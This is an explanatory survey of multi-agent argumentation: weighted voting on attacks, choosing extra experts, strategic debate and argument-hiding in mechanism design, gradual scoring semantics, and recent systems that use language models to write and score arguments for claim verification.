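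An attack is strong if one more expert could not reverse the vote's verdict on it, and weak otherwise. Let m be the greatest impact one expert could have on the attack, which is the impact of somebody who knows all its topics. An attack that holds is strong if its weight is greater than m, and an attack that fails is strong if its weight is −m or lower. The boundaries differ because an attack with a weight of exactly zero fails.

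The third class is for attacks that are beyond any doubt. An attack belongs to this class if more than a chosen number of voters with relevant expertise have voted on it and the margin exceeds a chosen share of the largest possible margin. In their example, Kontarinis and colleagues set these thresholds at four voters and one half.

An attack on which nobody has voted also counts as beyond any doubt, and the additional expert is not asked about attacks in this class. This is convenient because most pairs of arguments are unrelated, but it causes a problem when participants stay silent for strategic reasons. If everyone who knew of a serious objection had a reason not to raise it, the procedure would treat the objection's absence as settled.

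In the conference example, the reply about approximation methods attacks the complexity objection with a weight of 5. The complexity objection attacks the case for accepting the paper with a weight of −1, because reviewer 2 votes for this attack with an impact of 2, while reviewers 1 and 3 vote against it with impacts of 2 and 1. The objection about imperfections attacks the same case with a weight of 2. Since m is 3 for all three attacks, the reply's attack is strong and the other two are weak.

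A weak attack does not always make the decision uncertain, so Kontarinis and colleagues recompute the status of every argument for each possible combination of reversals among the weak attacks. They call an argument persistent if its status never changes. With two weak attacks, there are four graphs to check. The complexity objection is out in all of them because the strong attack from the reply defeats it, so it makes no difference whether it attacks the case for the paper. The case therefore depends only on the vote on imperfections, and stands unless that attack holds. The case for the paper, which the committee has to decide on, is the only argument in the example that is not persistent.

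### Choosing one more expert

The programme chair, who runs the committee, can now ask another reviewer. The chair knows each candidate's topics but not how the candidate would vote. A candidate could vote either way on each of three attacks, so each could lead to up to eight gameboards. Kontarinis and colleagues consider six candidates, and the table shows how each could affect the three attacks.

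| Candidate | Topics | Weak attacks the candidate could make strong | Could the candidate make the strong attack weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complexity, machine learning | neither | yes |
| 2 | complexity, knowledge representation | both | yes |
| 3 | complexity, cognitive science | complexity objection | yes |
| 4 | machine learning, knowledge representation | imperfections objection | no |
| 5 | machine learning, cognitive science | neither | no |
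| 6 | knowledge representation, cognitive science | both | no |

Comparing two candidates means comparing two sets of possible gameboards, and there is more than one sensible way to do it. The paper defines four:

- Candidate i necessarily dominates j if every gameboard that i could produce is better than every gameboard that j could produce.
- Candidate i possibly dominates j if some gameboard that i could produce is better than some gameboard that j could produce.
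- Candidate i optimistically dominates j if i's best gameboard is better than j's best.
- Candidate i pessimistically dominates j if i's worst gameboard is better than j's worst.

Here "better" means less controversial. A gameboard that settles one attack but unsettles another is not better than the original. Kontarinis and colleagues also use a looser definition in which ties count.

With ties counted, candidates 4, 5 and 6 each necessarily dominate candidate 1, because the worst they can do is leave matters as they are, and that is the best candidate 1 can do. Possible dominance does little to separate the candidates, since candidates 3 and 4 possibly dominate each other. The optimistic and pessimistic tests rank candidates 2 and 4 differently. Candidate 2 does better on the optimistic test because a favourable set of votes would settle everything, but it does worse on the pessimistic test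 because it could also unsettle the vote on approximation methods. Candidate 6 does at least as well as every other candidate on both tests.

If the chair cares only about which arguments are persistent, candidate 4 is as good as candidate 6. Either could make the paper's rejection secure by supporting the objection about imperfections, and neither could unsettle anything else. Candidate 6 could also settle the vote on the complexity objection, but that vote doesn't affect the decision. Kontarinis and colleagues prove that, in general, a candidate who is at least as good as another at settling attacks, on both the optimistic and pessimistic tests, is also at least as good at making arguments persistent, though the converse is false.

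The six candidates all know two topics, so two invented candidates are used here to show why knowing more topics can be a disadvantage. One knows only machine learning, and the other knows machine learning and complexity. The strong attack has a weight of 5, and no single expert's impact on it exceeds 3. If the narrower candidate, whose impact is 1, votes against the attack, its weight falls to 4 and it stays strong. If the broader candidate, whose impact is 3, votes against it, its weight falls to 2 and it becomes weak. A vote in favor would raise the weight to 6 or 8, but the attack is already strong. For this attack, adding the broader expert therefore risks creating controversy and cannot reduce it.

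### Does less controversy mean more accuracy?

A wider margin makes a verdict more reliable under favourable conditions. Suppose an attack is equally likely to hold or not before anyone votes, and that experts are right 70% of the time and err independently. A verdict with a margin of one vote is then right 70% of the time, with a margin of two 84%, and with a margin of three 93%. But if the three experts in the majority share one source, like the airbag experts with their handbook, the verdict is still right only 70% of the time. If the question is misleading and experts are right only 40% of the time, a verdict with a margin of three is wrong 77% of the time. A margin of three looks equally uncontroversial whether the experts err independently, share a source or are misled by the question.

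The definitions in the 2012 paper also favour agreement, because one more expert can make a weak verdict strong only by voting for it. Suppose an attack holds with a weight of 2 and m is 3. The most damaging contrary vote brings the weight to −1, which reverses the verdict but leaves it weak. Any reversal uses up part of the expert's impact in cancelling the existing margin, and what remains is too little to make the new verdict strong. A chair who chooses the candidate most able to settle a vote is therefore judging candidates by the effect they would have if they agreed with the committee.

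The conference example has this asymmetry. If candidate 6 supports the objection about imperfections, the weight of its attack rises to 5 and the rejection is secure. If candidate 6 opposes it, the weight falls to −1 and the paper is accepted, but this decision is as open to complaint as the rejection was. The acceptance may well be correct. A chair who stops as soon as the decision looks secure will stop after a supporting vote but may call another reviewer after an opposing one.

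The invented expert on machine learning and complexity raises the same difficulty. Choosing that candidate is risky because a contrary vote from someone who knows both topics would carry weight. But the same knowledge makes the candidate more likely to notice if the approximation methods do not work for this formalism. Choosing the candidate with narrower expertise keeps the verdict strong without making it any more likely to be right.

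Kontarinis and colleagues suggest weighing each possible gameboard by its probability instead of looking only at the best and worst, either by treating all outcomes as equally likely or by using prior information about the experts. The probabilities could also reflect accuracy, but a chair would then need to estimate how often each candidate is right. Suppose the present verdict on an attack has a 60% chance of being correct, and a new expert is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the expert's vote has enough weight to overturn the verdict, calling the expert raises the chance of a correct verdict to 80%. Otherwise, the verdict stands however the expert votes and the chance stays at 60%, although a vote in favour would make the verdict look safer.

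## Can skilled debaters change the outcome?

Agents on a gameboard may stay silent, so a side can gain an advantage by choosing which of its honest opinions to put forward and when.

### Target sets

To choose well, an agent can first work out which changes to the gameboard would give its side the outcome it wants. Each change adds or removes one disputed attack. A target set is a set of changes that would produce that outcome and includes no unnecessary changes. A side can have several target sets of different sizes.

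In the car debate, a is the claim that newspapers are unreliable, b the newspaper reports about airbags, c the airbag argument for safety and d the car's high speed. Before anyone votes, the only attack on the gameboard is b's fixed attack on c, so c fails. PRO's only target set is to add a's attack on b. CON needs no changes because it already has the outcome it wants. By the end of the debate, d's attack on c also holds. PRO's only target set is now to add a's attack on b and remove d's attack on c, because making only one of these changes would leave c with an undefeated attacker.

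The target sets also depend on the rule for accepting arguments, as Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues show in *Rewriting Rules for the Computation of Goal-Oriented Changes in an Argumentation System*. In their example, relabelled here, y and z both attack the issue x, and p and q attack each other. The agents may remove either attack on x, and may add attacks by p and q on y. Under the grounded rule, the only target set removes both attacks on x. Adding p's attack on y doesn't help, because p and q attack each other and so neither is accepted. If x only has to belong to at least one preferred extension, there are three target sets. Each removes z's attack on x, and then either removes y's attack or adds an attack on y by p or by q.

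### Why agents should usually stay within them

Bonzon reports that a move outside every target set brings a side no closer to its goal. Suppose an agent makes such a move, and some further set of changes would then reach the goal. The move and those changes together would also have reached it from the original gameboard, so together they contain one of the original target sets. That target set doesn't include the move, so the further changes must contain all of it, and the side still has at least as much to do as before.

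The move can also make things worse. At the start of the car debate, adding d's attack on c is outside PRO's target set, and if an agent adds it, PRO needs two changes instead of one. A move inside a target set always shortens that set by one change, although PRO's other target sets may grow.

This advice has two practical limits. A target set lists changes to verdicts, but an agent can only cast votes, and one vote may not be enough to change a verdict. The calculation also assumes that the other side does nothing. Kontarinis and colleagues add that an agent unsure of getting another turn may do better to say everything it can at once.

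### When a detour works better

A dominant strategy is one that an agent can't improve on, whatever the others do. Kontarinis and colleagues add an argument e to the car debate to show that playing within target sets is not dominant. For instance, e could be that the airbag's manufacturer has a good safety record. The agents can now also vote on whether b attacks e.

Nobody has voted yet, and agent 1 needs a's attack on b to hold for c to stand. Agents 2 and 3 would normally oppose that attack, but agent 2 is so attached to e that it will defend e against any attack. Agent 1 therefore votes that b attacks e, which has no bearing on c. To defend e, agent 2 votes that a attacks b. Agents 1 and 2 support a's attack on b with votes that weigh 2 each, and agent 3's vote against it weighs 1, so the attack holds and c stands.

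This lure works only if agent 2 votes that a attacks b. Agent 2 doesn't believe this, so Kontarinis and colleagues have to suspend the ban on false votes. Agent 2 must also forget about d, because its vote for d's attack on c would weigh 2, against 1 for agent 1's opposing vote, and c would fail again.

Their second example shows, without relying on false votes, that two sides playing within target sets are not always in equilibrium, because one side could do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. Four equally expert agents debate a new issue c. Agents 1 and 2 are CON, and agents 3 and 4 are PRO.

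If both sides stay within their target sets, CON wins. CON first votes that a attacks c, and PRO cancels that vote. CON then votes that b attacks c, agent 4 cancels that vote, and CON restores the attack with a second vote. PRO's last option is to vote that a attacks b. Agent 2 votes against it, the tie removes the attack, and PRO has no useful move left.

PRO can win by leaving its target sets after CON's first vote that b attacks c:

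1. Agent 4 votes that b attacks d and, on a later turn, that d attacks c. Neither vote helps PRO yet.
2. Agent 4 votes against b's attack on c, which drops out. Now c stands, because b defeats d, its only attacker.
3. Agent 1 votes that a attacks b. This defeats b and frees d, so c fails.
4. Agent 3 votes against d's attack on c, which drops out on a tie, and c stands.
5. Agent 2 votes against a's attack on b and later for b's attack on c. Now c fails.
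6. Agent 3 votes that a attacks b. The attack has two votes for and one against, so b fails and c stands.

Agent 2 can't vote again on a's attack on b, so PRO wins. The detour worked because it gave agent 1 a reason to vote for an attack it would otherwise not have voted on. Bonzon and Maudet call this kind of attack a switch because it defends the issue along one path through the graph and attacks it along another.

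CON could have avoided this in step 3 by choosing the other of its two target sets and restoring b's attack on c. Agent 2's vote would then have been enough to cancel agent 3's later vote, as in the first version. Target sets show an agent which changes would work now, but not which ones an opponent could later exploit.

### Supporting your own side can lose the debate

A similar problem arises when an agent adds a second vote to an attack that its own side has already won. Bonzon and Maudet call this a reinforcement move. In their example, four PRO agents and two CON agents debate an issue a, and every vote counts as one:

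1. Agent 5, for CON, votes that b attacks a.
2. Agent 1, for PRO, votes that c attacks b, and agent 2 reinforces this with a second vote.
3. CON votes that d attacks c, which frees b to defeat a.
4. Agent 1 votes against b's attack on a, which drops out.
5. Agent 5 votes that e attacks a, and agent 3 defends a by voting that b attacks e.
6. CON votes that f attacks d. This frees c, which defeats b, so a loses its defence against e.

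PRO now needs to remove the attack from c to b that it added itself. It could have done so if agent 1 alone had voted for the attack, but it cannot because agent 2 did too. Agent 2's vote protected PRO in step 2, when b threatened the issue, but it makes PRO lose in step 6 because the issue now depends on b.

Bonzon and Maudet also prove that, under their rules, a side that wins after reinforcing its own votes could have reached the same final gameboard without doing so. They therefore recommend a "wait and see" approach for agents that don't coordinate. They say reinforcement may still be useful in practice if a debate is short, since a large majority on one attack may persuade opponents to argue about something else.

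### Five strategies

These examples show what can happen but not how often, so Kontarinis and colleagues compared five strategies in simulated debates. An agent is winning if the issue has the same status on the gameboard as in its private graph.

| Strategy | What a losing agent does | What a winning agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Votes on a random attack | Passes |
| 1 | Votes only if its vote would change the status of the issue | Passes |
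| 2 | Votes on an attack in a target set, but only if its vote would change the verdict on that attack | Passes |
| 3 | Votes on any attack in a target set, even if its vote isn't enough to change the verdict | Passes |
| 4 | Does the same as in strategy 3 | Reinforces a verdict that the other side needs to change |

Strategy 1, the "wait and see" approach from 2011, can paralyse a group. If changing a verdict takes two votes, the first agent may not vote because its vote alone wouldn't change the verdict, and so the second never gets the chance to change it. Strategy 2 has the same problem, but strategies 3 and 4 don't.

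An agent often has several suitable votes to choose from. Under heuristic A, it picks one at random. Under heuristic B, it considers only the target sets with the fewest changes. Under heuristic C, it also prefers attacks whose verdict it can change alone. Some combinations make no difference, which leaves nine versions of strategies 1 to 4. All agents on a side used the same version, so there were 81 possible pairings of PRO and CON.

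### The simulation

Each simulated debate had 10 agents, 20 arguments and 6 topics. Each argument concerned one or two topics, and each agent knew one to three of them. The agents disputed 10 of the attacks, and the program assigned their opinions on these at random. The program generated 90 configurations, 10 for each split from nine PRO agents and one CON agent to one PRO and nine CON. It ran each configuration 10 times with each of the 81 pairings, for a total of 72,900 debates.

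When eight or nine agents were on the same side, that side almost always won. Kontarinis and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 50 configurations in which neither side had more than seven agents.

Skill made a large difference in these more balanced debates. PRO won 75% of them when it used strategy 4 and CON used strategy 1, but only 38% when the strategies were reversed. The agents, their opinions and their expertise were the same in both cases. So in at least 37 of every 100 debates, the winner depended on which side had the better strategy. PRO also won more debates than CON overall, which Kontarinis and colleagues attribute to the way the program generated balanced groups.

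When both sides used strategy 3 or 4, the result agreed with the merged graph 88% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 66%, when CON used strategy 4 and PRO used strategy 1, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Agreement with the view held by most agents depended less on the strategies. It was about 85% for nearly all pairings and fell to 70% at worst, again when CON was the more skilled side.

Surprisingly, the winner was the same in almost 95% of cases whether both sides were unskilled and used strategy 1 or both used the more advanced strategy 3 with heuristic C. Kontarinis and colleagues see this as an argument for simple strategies if an organiser can make sure everyone sticks to them. This is difficult to ensure, because either side can improve its chances by secretly switching to a more advanced strategy.

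The success of strategy 4 doesn't necessarily contradict the 2011 warning about reinforcement. The warning rests on a constructed example and a proof that reinforcement is never necessary under the 2011 rules, while the simulation measures average results under different rules. In the simulation, one agent's vote may be too weak to change a verdict, so a side often needs several. The simulation also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement, and strategy 3 gives a similar advantage without it.

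### Random votes and the cost of a debate

Random voting (strategy 0) produced the results closest to the merged graph. When both sides voted at random, the results agreed with the merged graph 97.6% of the time. When only one side did, agreement was still above 90% in almost every case tested. An agent voting at random doesn't avoid honest votes that hurt its own side, so more of the group's opinions reach the gameboard.

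But debates typically became about ten times longer when one side voted at random, for example 250 rounds instead of 25. The random side also won less often than it would have with strategy 3 or 4, but no less often than with strategy 1 or 2.

An organiser who only wants the pooled opinion can skip the debate and have all ten agents vote on all ten disputed attacks. This takes 100 votes and produces the merged graph itself. A debate can take fewer votes. When both sides used strategy 4 with heuristic C, a debate lasted 23.88 rounds on average, and agents cast a vote in 11.97 of them. With about 12 votes on average, these debates reached the merged result 88% of the time.

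Strategy 3 with the same heuristic took 35.29 rounds but slightly fewer votes, 10.36. Strategy 4 is faster because winning agents use their turns to reinforce verdicts instead of passing, but this also reveals more of their beliefs. The heuristic mattered much less. With strategy 4, picking votes at random instead of using heuristic C added less than one round.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The simulation by Kontarinis and colleagues has no correct answers, so it can't measure how often a debate gets the right result. How a skilled minority affects accuracy depends on how often the pooled opinion, represented by the merged graph, is right. Suppose the merged graph is right 80% of the time, and debates depart from it equally often whether it is right or wrong. Debates that agree with it 88% of the time are then right 73% of the time, and those that agree 66% of the time are right 60% of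 the time. If the merged graph is right only 40% of the time, the debates that agree with it less often do slightly better, at 47% against 42%.

Real experts who understand a subject well may be better at seeing which attacks are decisive, in which case skill would sometimes help the side that is right. Or the best tacticians may be professional advocates who know little about the subject. The simulation assigns strategies without regard to knowledge, so it can't test either possibility. The simulated experts must also vote truthfully, so all the differences in outcome come from their choices of what to say and when.

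### Hiding an argument

So far the agents have known the same arguments but disagreed about attacks. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) studied agents that agree about the attacks but each know only some of the arguments. They used mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested participants still produce a desired result.

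In their model, all agents announce arguments at the same time, and the system computes the grounded extension of everything announced. A verifier catches agents that make up arguments, but nobody can tell whether an agent has withheld one.

Suppose Paul wants c accepted and knows argument g, that the newspaper's engineers check its technical stories. Olga knows only b, the newspaper reports, and a third person knows only a, that newspapers are unreliable. Argument g attacks a, a attacks b, and b attacks c. If everyone announces everything they know, g defeats a, so b stands and c fails. If Paul keeps g to himself, a defeats b and c stands, so he wins by withholding a true and relevant fact.

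Rahwan and Larson assume that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. Paul would then gain nothing by hiding g, since he gets one argument accepted either way. Their example gives the agent in Paul's position a second argument that b also attacks, so hiding g raises the number of its arguments accepted from one to two.

### When is honesty the best strategy?

One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. Three attacks lead from g to c, so g indirectly defeats c. Suppose no agent knows two arguments where one directly or indirectly defeats the other. Rahwan and Larson prove that each agent's best strategy is then to announce every argument it knows, whatever the others do. The path may run through arguments that only other agents know, so Paul can break this condition without obviously contradicting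 himself.

In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé consider agents that each care about only one argument, as Paul does. Honesty is then safe under a weaker condition, that none of an agent's other arguments directly or indirectly defeats the one it cares about.

Even this condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose Paul also knows that the reported fault affected a different make of airbag, which attacks b directly. Now b fails whatever anyone else announces, so Paul has no reason to hide g, although g still indirectly defeats c. Rahwan and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example also counts against Rahwan and Larson's claim that their own condition is necessary. If Paul is honest, all three of his arguments are accepted, so he couldn't do better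 under their assumption either. Their proof shows that agents can gain by hiding arguments when the condition is broken, but not that they always do.

Both conditions are hard for well-informed agents to meet, because someone who knows a subject thoroughly usually knows facts that help each side. Suppose each additional argument an agent knows has an independent 10% chance of indirectly defeating the argument it cares about. An agent with two additional arguments then meets the weaker condition 81% of the time, and an agent with twenty meets it 12% of the time. The guarantee also requires every agent to meet the condition. If ten agents have two additional arguments each, the chance that all ten meet it is 12%.

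Without a verifier, agents can also claim to know arguments that they don't. Rahwan and colleagues show that honesty is still safe if it is also true that no argument the agent doesn't know could directly or indirectly defend the one it cares about. Most debates between agents with different expertise fail this condition. The car example fails it because a defends c and Paul doesn't know a.

### Can better rules stop agents from hiding things?

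Letting agents speak in turn instead of all at once would not solve the problem. Rahwan and Larson rely on a standard result called the revelation principle. If any protocol could guarantee the desired outcome, a protocol in which everyone reports what they know could guarantee it too, with honesty as the best strategy. Honest reporting is not Paul's best strategy, so no order of turns can guarantee the grounded extension of everything the three people know.

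*Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, examines the same question under a different acceptance rule, preferred extensions. A graph can have several preferred extensions, so the mechanism has to select one, which gives the agents another decision to influence.

These theorems don't apply directly to a gameboard, where agents hide their opinions about attacks instead of hiding arguments. The motive for hiding is the same, though. In the WikiLeaks debate, agent 1 believed that a attacked b, but saying so would have helped the other side.

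An opponent who knows the same fact can defeat Paul's tactic. If Olga also knows that engineers check the newspaper's stories, she will announce it, because it protects her own argument from a. Paul can hide g only while nobody else who knows it has a reason to reveal it. Opposing experts therefore have less room to withhold information when their knowledge overlaps than when each knows something the other doesn't.

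## How can arguments be scored by degree, and do language-model debates use such scores?

The grounded extension either accepts an argument or does not, so a claim that loses to one objection gets the same status as one that loses to ten. Gradual semantics are rules that instead give each argument a score. Researchers have long recommended such rules for online debates, and several recent systems use them to score arguments that language models write.

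### Scoring the car debate

Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, studied debates scored with the weighted h-categorizer, an extension of a rule that Besnard and Hunter published in 2001. Every argument has a weight between 0 and 1, which its attackers reduce:

score(a) = weight(a) / (1 + sum of the scores of a's attackers)

In the car debate, a attacks b, the newspaper reports, and b attacks c, the airbag argument. If all three have a weight of 1, the scores are:

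- a: 1 / 1 = 1
- b: 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5
- c: 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Olga's last objection, d, has no attacker, so it scores 1 and lowers c to 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.4.

The scores move in the same direction as the grounded rule's decisions, but less sharply. A second unanswered objection would lower c's score further, to 0.29, but wouldn't change the grounded rule's decision, because the rule already rejects c. The scores and the rule differ partly because b still scores 0.5 after a attacks it, so it still counts against c. This makes sense if a only casts doubt on the newspaper reports, but not if a refutes them.

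### What the score hides

Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues use two graphs to show that different debates can produce the same score. In the first, argument x has two attackers, each of which is attacked by an unanswered argument. Each attacker scores 0.5, so x also scores 0.5. In the second, argument y has a single unanswered attacker and scores 0.5 too. The grounded rule accepts x and rejects y, so a platform that published only the score would hide whether anyone had answered the objections.

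No cut-off on the scores can reproduce the grounded rule's decisions. In a chain where each argument attacks the next, the last argument's score alternates above and below 0.618 as the chain grows: 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.6, 0.625 and so on. The grounded rule rejects the last argument in a chain of four, which scores 0.6, but accepts x, which scores only 0.5.

Similar scores are also a poor sign that two agents know similar things. If one agent has x's graph and another has y's, both give a score of 0.5. If the second agent then learns one of the first agent's replies to the objection, its score rises to 0.67, so the two agents now disagree about the score even though they have more arguments in common.

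### Debates between agents who know different arguments

Like Rahwan and Larson, Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues assume that agents agree on which arguments attack which, but that each agent knows only some of the arguments. An agent's opinion is the score the issue gets from the arguments the agent knows.

The public graph starts with only the issue. In each round, every agent may add one argument that directly attacks something already in the graph. Each agent has a comfort zone, an interval around its own opinion. If the public score is outside this zone, the agent looks for an argument that would bring the score closer to its opinion. If the score is inside the zone, the agent adds only arguments that would keep it there.

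After each round, agents may learn the arguments that others have played. They are more likely to learn an argument if it moved the public score towards their own opinion. This rule models confirmation bias. The debate ends when no agent chooses to make another move.

In their two-agent example, relabelled here, p and q attack the issue x, while r and s attack p. With all the arguments in play, x scores 0.43. Agent 1 knows p, r and s, which gives x a score of 0.75. Agent 2 knows q and s and gives x 0.5, because s has nothing to attack until agent 2 learns p. The debate runs as follows:

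1. Agent 1 plays p and agent 2 plays q, so the public score falls from 1 to 0.33. Agent 2 learns p, and its opinion falls to 0.4.
2. Both agents play s, and the public score rises to 0.4.
3. Agent 1 plays r, and the public score rises to 0.43.

Agent 1 never learned q, so it still gives x a score of 0.75, but it has no arguments left to add. The debate has reached the score that all the arguments together support, although Agent 1 still strongly disagrees with that score.

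The simulations used 7 agents and 20 arguments, with 1,000 debates for each of six hypotheses. Each agent knew a random selection of the arguments. The table gives the correlations on a scale from −1 to 1. "Dissatisfaction" is the distance between the final public score and an agent's own opinion. The "pooled score" comes from a merged graph in which an argument weighs more if more agents know it.

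| First quantity | Second quantity | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of learning | Distance of the outcome from the pooled score | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Width of the comfort zone | Number of agents comfortable at the end | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Probability of learning | Average dissatisfaction | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| Number of agents with identical knowledge | Their average dissatisfaction | −0.29 | −0.24 |
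| Number of arguments an agent knows at the start | Its dissatisfaction | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Probability of learning | Spread of final opinions | −0.67 | −0.62 |

Agents who know more arguments tend to end less dissatisfied, but the correlation of −0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation. One possible reason for the correlation is that knowledgeable agents have more arguments to play, so they can influence the score more. Another is that an agent who knows nearly every argument starts with roughly the opinion that a thorough debate would reach, so it could end satisfied without saying anything.

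Knowing a lot helped more than being in a large group. The public graph contains each argument only once, however many agents play it, so several agents who know the same few arguments can contribute no more together than one of them could alone.

In the second version, agents also vote for the arguments they know, including those they have just learned, and against the rest. The balance of votes sets each argument's weight. With voting, learning no longer brings the outcome noticeably closer to the pooled score. The other hypotheses still hold, but the evidence on knowledge is doubtful because the paper reports exactly the same correlation and p-value for both versions.

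This way of voting works badly for experts because it treats not knowing an argument as a reason to reject it. If one of seven agents knows an objection and the others never learn it, the formula gives the objection a weight of 0.14. At full weight, this objection alone would lower the issue's score from 1 to 0.5, but at 0.14 it lowers the score only to 0.87.

In this model, the closest thing to a right answer is the score the issue would get if every argument were public. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues define this score, but none of their six hypotheses is about whether debates reach it. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) cites their simulations in support of scoring debates by degree, but it uses a different rule, DF-QuAD, which those simulations did not test.

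### When a language model writes the arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use DF-QuAD to decide whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those. The model then gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is. DF-QuAD combines these scores, and the system answers "true" if the claim's final score is above 0.5.

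DF-QuAD allows arguments to support one another as well as attack. It combines the scores of an argument's attackers, v₁, v₂ and so on, into one number, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, and does the same for its supporters. If the supporters' number is larger, the argument's score rises from its starting point by the difference between the two numbers multiplied by the remaining distance to 1. If the attackers' number is larger, the score falls towards 0 in the same way.

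Freedman and colleagues give the example of a claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model rates the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking argument at 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, it ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, and the system labels it true. When asked directly, the same model labels the claim false.

The choice of rule greatly affects the scores. If every starting score in the car debate is 1, DF-QuAD gives c a score of 1 before Olga's last objection and 0 after it, while the h-categorizer gives it 0.67 before and 0.4 after.

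Freedman and colleagues tested their method on three sets of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning problems and medical exam questions. Half the claims in each set were true. When the model also rated the claim itself, the simpler version of the method did better than direct questioning in 8 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, tied in 4 and did worse in 10. Its results were best on misconceptions, where it did better in five of seven comparisons, and worst on medicine, where it did better in one of eight.

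Much of this accuracy came from the model's own opinion of the claim. When the claim's starting score was 0.5 instead, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell in 21 of the 22 combinations. For example, GPT-4o mini judged 74% of the medical claims correctly when asked directly, 71% with the full method, and 62% with the arguments alone.

### Arguments from several models

When one model argues both sides, the sides don't differ in expertise. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects arguments for and against each claim from three small models, Llama, Mistral and Phi, and merges them into one graph. GPT-4o mini rates the arguments, and DF-QuAD computes the result. The table shows the percentage of claims each method got right on the same three kinds of claim, using one level of arguments.

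| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single small model | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Merged arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Merged arguments, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

Merging clearly helps on the reasoning claims when GPT-4o mini does not rate the claim itself. Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim makes a much larger difference, about 13 percentage points on average across all versions of the method. When it does rate the claim, the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o mini alone. The small models' arguments improve its answers about misconceptions but worsen its answers about medicine. Ng and colleagues suggest this may be because the small models know less about medicine.

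Ng and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge debates between pairs of small models, with one model defending the correct answer. In debates between Llama and Phi about misconceptions, the judge was right 82% to 84% of the time when Llama defended the correct answer, but only 59% to 68% when Phi did. The formal rule was right 82% of the time with arguments from the same two models. In this method, each model writes arguments for both sides, so the result does not depend on which model defends the correct answer.

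*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to questions with several possible answers. Three instances of GPT-4o mini act as experts and propose answers. Each answer gets its own tree of arguments, and the system picks the answer with the highest score. It did better on four of seven benchmarks, equally well on one and worse on two than the best of four baselines that used the same model without an argument graph. The largest gain was again on the misconceptions benchmark, from 82.6% to 88.2%.

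In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) used a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to predict the outcomes of real debates. Their 2,186 cases include Supreme Court arguments, formal debates and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. A prediction counts as correct if it names the side that won, whether or not that side was right. The model predicted 74.4% of cases correctly when asked directly, 76.4% by majority vote over five answers, and at most 65.7% with the method of Freedman and colleagues.

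Han and colleagues' own method writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the transcript and is 78.4% accurate. The claim's starting score comes from a separate model specialised for choosing between fixed answers, which is 77.0% accurate without any arguments, so the argument graph adds only 1.4 points. With a neutral starting score, the method is 74.8% accurate, about the same as direct questioning.

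The formal rule seems to improve accuracy somewhat. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same arguments, ratings and starting score and had it choose an answer without the rule, it got 75.1% right, compared with 78.4% for the rule. The gain came from cases where the separate model was uncertain. Where that model gave one answer a probability of at least 80%, applying the rule corrected 25 errors and introduced 33 new ones.

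### CHAL, a council with an adjudicator

These experiments all use questions with recorded answers. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) argue that debate is most valuable for questions that have no recorded answer, such as whether free will exists. In their system, the Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language (CHAL), each council member is a language model with a persona based on a theory of knowledge, such as empiricism or supernaturalism.

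Each member writes down its thesis and the definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims behind it. All of these have a strength between 0 and 1, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. By default, the system computes the strength of a thesis with n claims as

thesis strength = average claim strength × n / (n + 1)

A thesis with only one claim can therefore never score above 0.5. Adding claims raises the score, so nine claims with a strength of 0.75 give a stronger thesis (0.675) than four claims with a strength of 0.8 (0.64). This is questionable if the thesis depends on every claim being true, since each additional claim is then another way for it to be wrong.

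In each round, every member challenges every other member's position, and the defender refutes the challenge, concedes or defers. An adjudicator, also a language model, then gives each side a logic score and an ethics score without seeing the members' personas. Each side's total is a weighted average of the two scores, with fixed weights. If one side leads by at least a set threshold, it wins and its critique or rebuttal is judged valid. Otherwise, the exchange is unresolved. A defender that loses must weaken part of its position, while one that wins may strengthen it.

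Changing only the weights can change the verdict. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.1. If only logic counts, the challenger leads by 0.3 and the critique is valid. If only ethics counts, the defender leads by 0.4 and the rebuttal is valid. With equal weights, the totals are 0.55 and 0.60, a gap smaller than the threshold, so the exchange is unresolved.

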